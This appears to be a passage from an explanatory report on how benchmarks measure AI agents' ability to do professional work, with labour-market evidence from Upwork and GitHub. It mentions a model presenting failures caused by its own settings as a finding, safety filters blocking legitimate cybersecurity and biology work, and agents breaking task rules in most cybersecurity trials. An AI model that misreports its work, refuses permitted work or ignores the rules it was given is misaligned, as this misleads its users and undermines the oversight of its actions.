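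Ho did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do all three tasks. For example, if Claude wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff did, they would concentrate on asking good follow-ups during the recording. He thought his work would keep shifting in this way for some years.

### Eleven tasks for a new employee

Epoch AI turned this idea into a larger test in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

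Epoch AI judged the results against rubrics that reflect what it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65%, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

Hong and colleagues caution that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

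In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the maximum amount of text each could generate, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

This mistake shows why a rubric score can be a poor guide to whether work is usable. Even with correct code and clear writing, the report could have misled its readers about the experiment's main result. To correct it, someone would have to notice the cause, raise the limit and rerun the experiment.

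In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch AI's style. It packed so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to see the point. One of Epoch AI's designers made a simple, clean chart for the same task. No written instruction specified how much to leave out, so the model had to infer this from the examples.

The best models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

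### What eleven tasks can show

If all tasks count equally, each makes up about 9% of the average, so a model that went from 20% to 80% on one task would gain more than five points overall. Each model also had only one attempt, so a lucky or unlucky run could affect the ranking. The large gap between the leaders' work and Epoch AI's standard is therefore much better evidence than small differences between models.

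Epoch AI chose the tasks, set the standard and evaluated the work. Its staff know better than an outsider what they need, so nobody had to guess what a "reasonable client" would accept. But they may insist on house habits that other employers wouldn't care about. The results apply to one small research institute, and a hospital or insurance company could get quite different ones.

The 65% would also be easier to interpret if humans had been scored under the same conditions. Employees can ask a colleague what a brief means and show a draft before they finish, which the models could not do. A new employee with one attempt and no help would probably not reach 100% on every task.

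The choice of tasks lowered the average too. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in the set and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

The difference is small for one task but would grow if Epoch AI kept removing tasks as AI learned to do them. The average could then stay near 65% for years while staff handed more of their work to AI, so the number of tasks removed is also an important result.

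On 17 November, Hong published a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Both newer models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 had led the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete briefs, with 41.3% a week earlier.

### Two thousand files and eight hours

SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Nine of the test's 11 fields are types of work: chip design, hardware, materials science, cybersecurity, biology, trading, software, law and finance. The other two are alignment, which includes whether a model follows the rules of its task, and the ability to improve AI models.

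Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis left government, real estate and insurance out of GDPx because it expects AI companies to earn their first large revenues elsewhere. GDPx therefore covers expensive expert work that AI companies have strong reasons to pursue, and is not a sample of the whole economy, despite its name.

In one GDPx finance task, the agent joins work on a fictional deal in which a private equity fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The facts it needs are scattered among about 2,000 files, as they might be for a junior employee. In GDPval's golf-club task, by contrast, the model received two Word files that both belonged in the finished manual.

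Agents have up to eight hours per task and run in their developer's own scaffold where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 used Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra used Codex and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used Antigravity, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. SemiAnalysis tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
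|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | not given |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.4% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.9% | not given |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.7% | not given |

If the listed cost covers one attempt, then counting failed attempts, Opus 5.5 cost roughly $430 per success and Gemini 4 Carbon about $150.

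### One attempt at a time

The GDPx score is pass@1, which usually means the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Each model attempts each task three times, which gives a steadier estimate than one attempt would.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks three times each. It solves one task every time, three others once each, and the remaining six never. It has succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts, so its pass@1 is 20%. The score would be 40% if a task counted as solved when any of its three attempts succeeded, and 10% if all three had to succeed. Pass@1 is the most useful of these scores for someone who plans to give an agent a task once and use the result.

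Every field counts equally towards the final score, however many tasks it has. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 scored 12% overall, so it must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields.

A zero does not show how close a model came, because a legal memo with one missing document fails just as an empty file does. Other tests suggest that current models can do part of this work. IBTimes UK reports that a separate legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, gives models a detailed brief and has them find the relevant facts across several documents. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 there, which would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra scored above zero. The difference in results may come from the detailed brief, the number of files or newer models, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out after GDPx.

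Models can also sometimes search through files successfully. In Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent test, they answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, spends on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, a stricter requirement than pass@1. But each question tells the model what to look for, while in a 2,000-file deal the model may also have to decide which facts matter.

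### The effect of safety filters

AI companies run safety filters, also called classifiers, to detect requests or answers that could help with dangerous activities, such as hacking or making biological weapons. These filters can also block legitimate work that looks similar. SemiAnalysis said that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without these three fields, GPT-6 Astra would rank first instead of third. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to looser filters.

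The filters can explain part of the ranking but not why all the scores are so low. GPT-6 Astra's 9.6% is an average over 11 fields. Even if it had scored zero in all three affected fields, its average over the other eight would be only 13.2% (9.6 × 11 ÷ 8). It ranked first on those eight, so no other model could have averaged more than 13.2% on them.

Whether to count blocked tasks as failures depends on what the result is for. A biologist who wants to use the product needs to know how it performs with its filters on, while someone forecasting what AI can do needs the result without filters, which may be much better in these fields.

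The models also often ignored instructions about how to work. Tamindir reports that they broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. An employer could not let such an agent use its systems unsupervised, even if the agent solved every task.

### Tasks from companies that sell training data

Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the GDPx tasks. They have experience designing work for models and checking the answers. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose tasks passed its quality checks the first time.

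These suppliers benefit if the test is hard, because a field where every model scores zero looks like one where AI companies need to buy more data. The same start-ups may also sell similar tasks to the companies whose models GDPx tests. Scores would then rise fastest for the companies that bought the most, and the improvement might be limited to that kind of task. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, which would help only if the new tasks differed from the data the start-ups sell.

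The tasks may still be fair. When every model fails every legal task, the reason may be that legal work is hard, that the instructions are unclear or that the scoring rule is too strict. Having lawyers attempt the tasks with the same files, scoring and eight-hour limit would help to show which. Flawed tasks are a real risk, since SemiAnalysis itself found in a quality check that nearly half the tasks in another popular coding benchmark were broken.

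### Professional files checked by a program

Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of work than GDPx and relies less on human or AI judges than the other tests of professional work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to collect its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing and finance to video editing. They grouped the occupations using O*NET, the US database that GDPval also used. About a fifth of the tasks were still awaiting a final check when the paper came out in June.

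Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened the submissions, engineers turned them into tasks that an agent could attempt, and a committee of experts checked the reference answers and scoring rules. A task had to meet three requirements:

- **It matches professional practice**, including the software that people in the field would use.
- **It is a whole piece of work.** Applying a colour filter to a video is too small. Moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race is large enough, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, combine the two videos and match the colours.
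- **Someone can check the result objectively.** "Design a role-playing game with monsters" has no correct answer. Rebuilding an existing game does, because a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare them.

The agent works on a virtual computer that contains the input files and professional software. It receives a description of the task but not the reference answer. The committee checks that the agent has enough information, so it has less missing context to find than in GDPx or at Epoch AI. The agent mainly has to work out how a professional would do the job and which program to use.

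Most tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet to earn any points. For example, a program that controls a milling machine must not make the cutting tool collide with anything. If it passes, the scoring code measures how closely the finished part matches the required shape. An agent that made an accurate part but let the tool hit the clamp would score zero, while one that avoided collisions but made a slightly inaccurate part might score 0.7.

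This rule makes sense for a collision, which could wreck the machine. It is less reasonable when the condition is that a file opens without errors, since a colleague might fix the file in a minute. The code can also reject a good solution that the task's author did not anticipate, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified did. The committee looks for scoring limits that are too narrow or too generous, but it can miss cases that only appear when many agents try the task.

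Sun and colleagues reject tasks that can only be scored by asking an AI model whether the result looks right. For the few tasks that need an AI judge, such as those with video, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program adds up the answers. These rules avoid the vague overall verdict that caused problems for the Center for AI Safety's judge, but they exclude much of the open-ended work that models did worst on in Epoch AI's tests.

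### Full marks and partial credit

The paper reports each agent's full-pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earned full marks, and its mean score, which also includes partial credit. The group divided the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that leading agents could partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks that together cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. A few tasks appear in more than one tier.

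In the table, each tier shows the full-pass rate followed by the mean score, both in percent:

| Scaffold and model | All tasks, full passes | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0 / 11.2 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 22.0 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0 / 5.2 |
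| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.4 | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8 | 26.9 / 60.2 | 10.9 / 27.5 | 0 / 5.2 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1 | 26.1 / 48.3 | 10.9 / 23.6 | 0 / 3.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2 | 20.9 / 54.3 | 12.7 / 29.1 | 0 / 10.0 |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 6.6 | 9.0 / 30.4 | 7.3 / 17.0 | 0 / 2.3 |

A full-pass rate of 2.6% in the hardest tier is one task out of 38. Scaffolds affected the results, as Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of all tasks in Cursor but 13.2% in Claude Code. Across well-built scaffolds, though, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. Spending more did not reliably help. Fable 5's runs in Claude Code cost about $2,400 in total, while GPT-5.5 passed slightly more tasks in Codex for $570.

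The paper also compares its results with Terminal-Bench, an ordinary agent benchmark of about 100 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, but it fully passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux and need no graphical desktop. The model and scaffold were the same and the number of tasks was similar, so the difference comes from the tasks and how strictly the code scores them. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are longer and require more specialist knowledge.

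### Why agents failed, and which tasks they faced

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause and found that in about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They concluded that agents lacked professional knowledge more than the ability to carry out a plan. The agent often wrote a quick script where an expert would have opened specialist software. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for graphical programs, but most agents rarely used such programs.

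The set-up may have encouraged this, because most of the scaffolds were coding tools that run commands, to which the group had added tools for clicking and typing on a desktop. An agent used to writing scripts would naturally keep writing them. The breakdown covers only one model in one scaffold, so it may not apply to others.

Agents did best and worst in different fields than they did in GDPx. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged about 50% to 55% in business and legal work, while every model in GDPx scored zero in law. Partial credit probably explains much of this gap, because an agent can earn half the points on every legal task without completing any. Education was the weakest field, with average scores below 25%.

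The paper's headline figure is that mainstream agents fully passed, on average, fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. That tier consists of tasks that current agents fail, so the figure mostly reflects how the group chose them. Task selection also raises scores on the Near-Term tier, which contains tasks that agents could already partly do. Full-Spectrum gives a fairer picture because it includes tasks from every field. The best agents fully passed about one in five of its tasks, or slightly more.

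Choosing tasks that current models fail also makes later progress look faster. Agents may have failed some of those tasks only through bad luck in a few runs, so the next model can score higher without being any better. To limit training on the test, Sun and colleagues keep most of their tasks private and plan to swap some of them into the public set from time to time.

### The scores of November 2026

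OpenAI reported new results for Agents' Last Exam when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to IBTimes UK, the model's partial-credit score was 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2's and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI also estimated that the model cost about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2.

These are only differences, so they don't show how many assignments either model completed. The results cover 122 tasks, while the public set in June had about 150, so they are not comparable with the June table. The Near-Term and Full-Spectrum tiers together have 122 tasks, so the comparison may leave out the hardest ones.

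Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The exclusions probably don't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead, since Fable 5.2 would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to close the gap.

A higher partial-credit score does not always mean more finished tasks. In June, GPT-5.5 had a higher mean score on the Near-Term tasks with ALE-Claw, the group's own simple scaffold, than with Codex (67.4% against 64.7%), but it fully passed fewer of them (32.8% against 38.1%). GPT-6.2 Astra could likewise earn more partial credit than Fable 5.2 but complete fewer assignments.

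## Freelance demand and shipped software as the scores rose

Test scores cannot show whether clients have stopped hiring people for a kind of work, or whether companies that use AI deliver more to their customers, but hiring records from Upwork and code records from GitHub give some evidence on both. The main studies of these records use data that end between March and June 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4.17%. They cover a period when agents could complete few freelance projects, and do not capture any effect of the models that later reached 41.3%.

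### Fewer contracts in the most exposed fields

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They collected every profile they could find by search in March 2026 and kept freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

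Each freelancer received an exposure score based on their field. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could finish in half the time or less, at the same quality, with only a language model to help. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the highest in the sample. Siddiq and Zhang compared how contracts in more and less exposed fields changed after ChatGPT's release. The comparison assumes that without generative AI, contracts in all fields would have followed parallel trends.

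Contracts in the most exposed fields fell about 7% relative to a field with no exposure, and the gap was 9.6% over the last four quarters. More than half of the quarterly counts were zero, so the calculation adds one to every count before taking logarithms. The 7% is therefore a fall in contracts plus one, and a freelancer who used to get two contracts a quarter would have lost about 10% of them.

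Siddiq and Zhang also examined which parts of a freelancer's profile mattered to clients. For each quarter, they predicted the number of contracts from the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on Upwork and hourly rate. To measure each part's contribution, they added it to every possible combination of the other parts and averaged the change in the prediction. In the most exposed fields, the combined contribution of the self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

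Much of the 7.8% follows from the loss of contracts, because the four contributions must add up to the predicted number. The rise in the contribution of price is more informative, but it is small, and that contribution was already shifting slightly in exposed fields before ChatGPT. Two further tests support the result: in exposed fields, freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and work moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may now see freelancers as more interchangeable because AI evens out the quality of their work. A summary in UCLA Anderson Review adds that cheaper freelancers can use AI to improve their work. That is plausible, but the profiles and contracts do not record who used AI.

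The sample could understate the loss because it leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, and they may have lost the most work. It could also overstate the loss because it leaves out freelancers who joined after 2022, and some contracts may have gone to them instead of disappearing.

The decline began long before agents could complete freelance projects. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a study of another large set of freelance job data, found that posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. This drop is larger than the 7% decline partly because the study compares two selected groups of jobs and counts posts, not contracts won by established freelancers.

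A client can stop hiring freelancers even when AI cannot do the whole job. Someone who used to pay $200 for an article may now ask a chatbot for a draft and spend an hour correcting it. The freelancer loses the contract even though the draft would fail a test of whether a client would accept it as delivered. A low automation rate therefore did not mean freelancers' income was safe.

### What clients still post

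*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job posts on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork depends on clients hiring freelancers, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI creates work for freelancers. The results come from the companies' own data, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

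An automatic classifier sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Video and animation made up 1% of conversations and 10% of posts. The table gives the change in some categories' share of all posts between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

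| Category | Change in share of posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | +0.04 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | −0.14 |
| Data analysis and testing | −0.29 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share of Upwork posts in one year. Chin and colleagues tested for a wider pattern by dividing each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If people replace freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with a ratio above one should lose share of posts and the others should gain it. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted this pattern, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Another 14 lost share despite a ratio below one, and six gained share despite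 a ratio above one.

The paper's abstract understates this by saying there is "not a simple substitution pattern". That is fair, since 20 categories did not fit the pattern, but someone who reads only the abstract could miss that two thirds of the categories did.

The changes match the Remote Labor Index only roughly. Writing lost share, and Mazeika and colleagues had left it out of their test because AI already did it well. Video gained share, and agents mostly failed at it. But graphic design barely changed, although logos and advertisements were among the agents' first successes. Web development lost the most and mobile development gained the most. Both are largely programming, so differences in what AI can do probably don't explain the contrast. Clients may have started building simple websites themselves, or they may just have wanted more apps.

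These figures are also shares of a shrinking number of posts, so a category can gain share while its freelancers receive fewer offers. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the total number of Upwork posts fell, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast.

Chin and colleagues also looked at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Clients offered 52% larger fixed budgets for these projects than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The projects seem to be larger, but they listed only about 5% more tasks on average, so the extra work must come mainly from bigger tasks.

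This does not show that AI made the projects grow. A company that wants a chatbot connected to its ordering system may have had a large budget anyway. The budgets are also the amounts clients posted, which may differ from what they paid.

People who win contracts may still use AI for some of the work, which Upwork's records count as human. Most of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market.

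### A company that set out to double its output

Software companies keep detailed records of each code change, which makes it easier to track work after someone writes it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by the company's 802 developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

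Part of this increase may have had other causes, such as a change in what the company was building. He and his colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their cautious estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a productive developer may use more AI because they have more to do.

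He and colleagues found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces, as people who have to meet a numerical target can do. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and developers opened more pull requests for new features and bug fixes, not just for routine updates. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures whether the new code was useful to customers.

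The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's first trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI, also used large, old projects.

### Where the extra code went

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each person had about twice as many to review.

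| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that received a written comment grew only about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and approved many more without commenting. The company kept up by having software do much of the checking.

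The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and the study did not count failures that customers noticed. He and colleagues consider the company a near-ideal case and its gains an upper bound for the industry.

Code review data from open-source AI projects are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 224 organisations on GitHub, found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, under 30%. But people reviewed only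 about half of their work in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so AI cannot be the whole reason.

### From lines of code to apps that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to finished software. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

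The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: code autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of the software that others can install.

| Output per developer | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
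| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain measured in lines of code was more than 50 times as large as the gain measured in releases.

These multiples are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 100. Less active developers gained more in percentage terms, which raises the average. The figure for releases also comes from a much smaller group, because most developers had published none in the weeks before adopting the tool, so some of the drop between the rows may reflect different people. The records cover only public projects, and a large new program might take longer to reach its first release than the months Demirer and colleagues observed.

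They then checked whether consumers had benefited, using data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores since mid-2025, mildly on Google Play and little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps never attracted even a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to discover them, but the data are not enough to determine which.

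### Speeding up one stage of several

Simple arithmetic explains why a large gain in coding can become a small one in finished products. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a new feature, and AI lets it write the code four times as fast. In the last column, reviewers also need more time because there is more code to read:

| Stage | Without AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, longer review |
|---|---|---|---|
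| Planning | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Writing code | 40 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Review | 15 hours | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| Testing and release | 25 hours | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 70 hours | 80 hours |
| Features in the same time | 1 | 1.43 | 1.25 |

The general formula for the middle column is:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of time the stage used to take (0.4), and k is how many times faster it has become (4). Even if writing the code took no time, the team would finish only 1.67 times as many features (1 ÷ 0.6).

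The formula assumes that the hours saved on coding can go into the other stages, but often different people do that work. If the only two people allowed to approve changes are already busy 90% of the time, the team can merge at most about 11% more, however much code it writes. To merge more than that, it has to train more reviewers, check less carefully or automate some of the checks. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of each.

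Demirer and colleagues modeled this second situation, in which human effort at later stages stays fixed. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other, and zero means that it cannot do so at all. At 0.25, if code has a weight of 40% in the next stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by at most 19%.

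The estimate comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains in the table, so it doesn't independently prove that people are the bottleneck. Gains would shrink in the same way if much of the new code were of little value, or if developers had no reason to publish more releases.

Customer demand also limits real output. A team that delivers 25% more features has not raised its real output by 25% if its customers have no use for them. Data from the four app stores suggest that this limit already matters for consumer software. It may matter less for companies' internal tools, which none of the stores cover.

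### What use reveals about ability

The same records can make AI look weaker than it is. At the company with the mandate, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and about twice its earlier level after nine months. A study that ended after three months would have missed much of the gain, though part of the later growth may come from better models, and He and colleagues could not separate that effect from practice. Companies also need time to change how they review code, and few have unlimited budgets for AI tools. The records also show no effect when an agent could do a task but nobody has given it access to the files.

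Heavy use can also make AI look more capable than it is. The company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026, but the label does not show how much a developer had to explain, correct or rewrite. Spending does not show this either. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code costs per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

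To compare field data with the evaluations directly, researchers would need to know which tasks people gave to an agent, how long they spent checking the results and whether they used them unchanged. Counts of contracts, pull requests or releases don't include this information. An agent that passes 40% of a company's tasks might save no time if finding the good results takes longer than doing the work. One that passes 5% might save hours every day if those are the tasks the company repeats most often.

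## Why the evaluations give different figures

Recent best results on paid work range from 12% in GDPx to 84.9% in GDPval. The table compares how the main evaluations choose, describe and judge their tasks:

| Evaluation | Source of tasks | How fully specified | Judge | What counts as success | Left out | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Complete brief, only the necessary files | Three trained evaluators | A client would accept it in place of the professional's work | Most writing, client contact, teamwork | 41.3% of projects, November 2026 |
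| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Complete request, only the necessary files | Experts from the same occupation, blind | At least as good as the expert's work | Physical work, contact with people, company software | 84.9% of comparisons, April 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Complete request, cluttered folders | AI model with a rubric | The answer contains the expected facts | Web research, other professions | 30%, February 2026 |
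| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Complete instructions | Mostly programs | Even odds of success at a given task length | Contact with people, unclear goals | No reliable figure above 16 hours, May 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers of open-source projects | Short request and project rules | Programs and an AI model with a rubric | No fault that would block a merge | Revision after a maintainer's comments | 49.1% of points, November 2026 |
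| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch AI's own work | About what a new employee would get | Epoch AI, with a rubric | Up to the standard for employees | Questions to colleagues, second attempts | 65% of requirements, no task accepted, October 2026 |
| GDPx | Start-ups that sell training data | Facts scattered among many files | Pass-or-fail scoring | A single attempt passes | Government, real estate, insurance | 12% of attempts, November 2026 |
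| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals' finished projects | Complete description, but no method | Mostly programs | Full marks | Work with no checkable result | 24% of public tasks, June 2026 |

Seven of the eight results are percentages, but of different things, such as projects, comparisons or requirements. A model that meets 65% of Epoch AI's requirements has not necessarily done better than one that completes 41.3% of freelance projects.

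### One model, two scores

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval in autumn 2025, while no agent scored above 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 was evaluated on both, so its results are the most directly comparable. Its work was at least as good as the professional's in about 39% of GDPval comparisons, but in only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

The automation rate and GDPval's win-or-tie rate have almost the same definition. Mazeika and colleagues describe the automation rate as the chance of a win or tie against the professional, and Brand and Burnham consider GDPval's rate the most comparable figure.

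The gap was even wider for GPT-5.5, a newer model, which scored 84.9% on GDPval in April 2026 and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index in July. Nobody has published an experiment that changes one feature of these tests while keeping the others fixed, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

### Kind of work and software

One public project in the Remote Labor Index requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds, based on photos from different angles, and five animations of the model. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. One GDPval task requires the text of an email in which a government service representative answers a question about the retirement plan for US federal employees.

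Mazeika and colleagues argued that models scored highly on GDPval because they were close to human experts on work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own results partly fit this explanation, since some of the few accepted projects needed only text or code, and many failures were in visual or interactive work that agents could not check.

Some tasks are also harder because of the software they require. An agent can create a spreadsheet or a slide deck with a few lines of Python, but for a 3D design it may need professional programs, some of which, such as Fusion 360, do not run on the Linux desktop the testers used.

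But the kind of work can't explain all the low scores. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, even though legal work is mostly text.

### APEX-Agents: office work in cluttered folders

APEX-Agents also tests office work, and its tasks take experts about two hours, compared with about seven for GDPval. Yet its best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval. Longer tasks and multimedia work can't explain this gap.

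In one task, the agent calculates what the shareholders' payouts would be worth today if a company became a real estate investment trust, a type of property company with special tax rules. The task's folder has the company's documents and a spreadsheet for the calculation, but also files on other companies and projects. In about 90% of tasks the agent replies with text, and in the rest it produces a file.

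Finding the right files is only one possible reason for the low score. Mercor, the company that made the test, also used AI models to make the tasks harder. This lowers scores whether or not the harder versions resemble normal work, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much it had distorted the selection of tasks. Grading against a rubric of facts may also be stricter than having an expert compare two documents as a whole.

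The scaffold may also have held the models back. It offers 79 tools, including one for editing document footers, and the agent has to choose which to load. Many only wrap common Python libraries that the models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspected that a coding scaffold such as Claude Code would do better. Agents' Last Exam later gave mixed evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 did better in Cursor than in Claude Code.

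### Length

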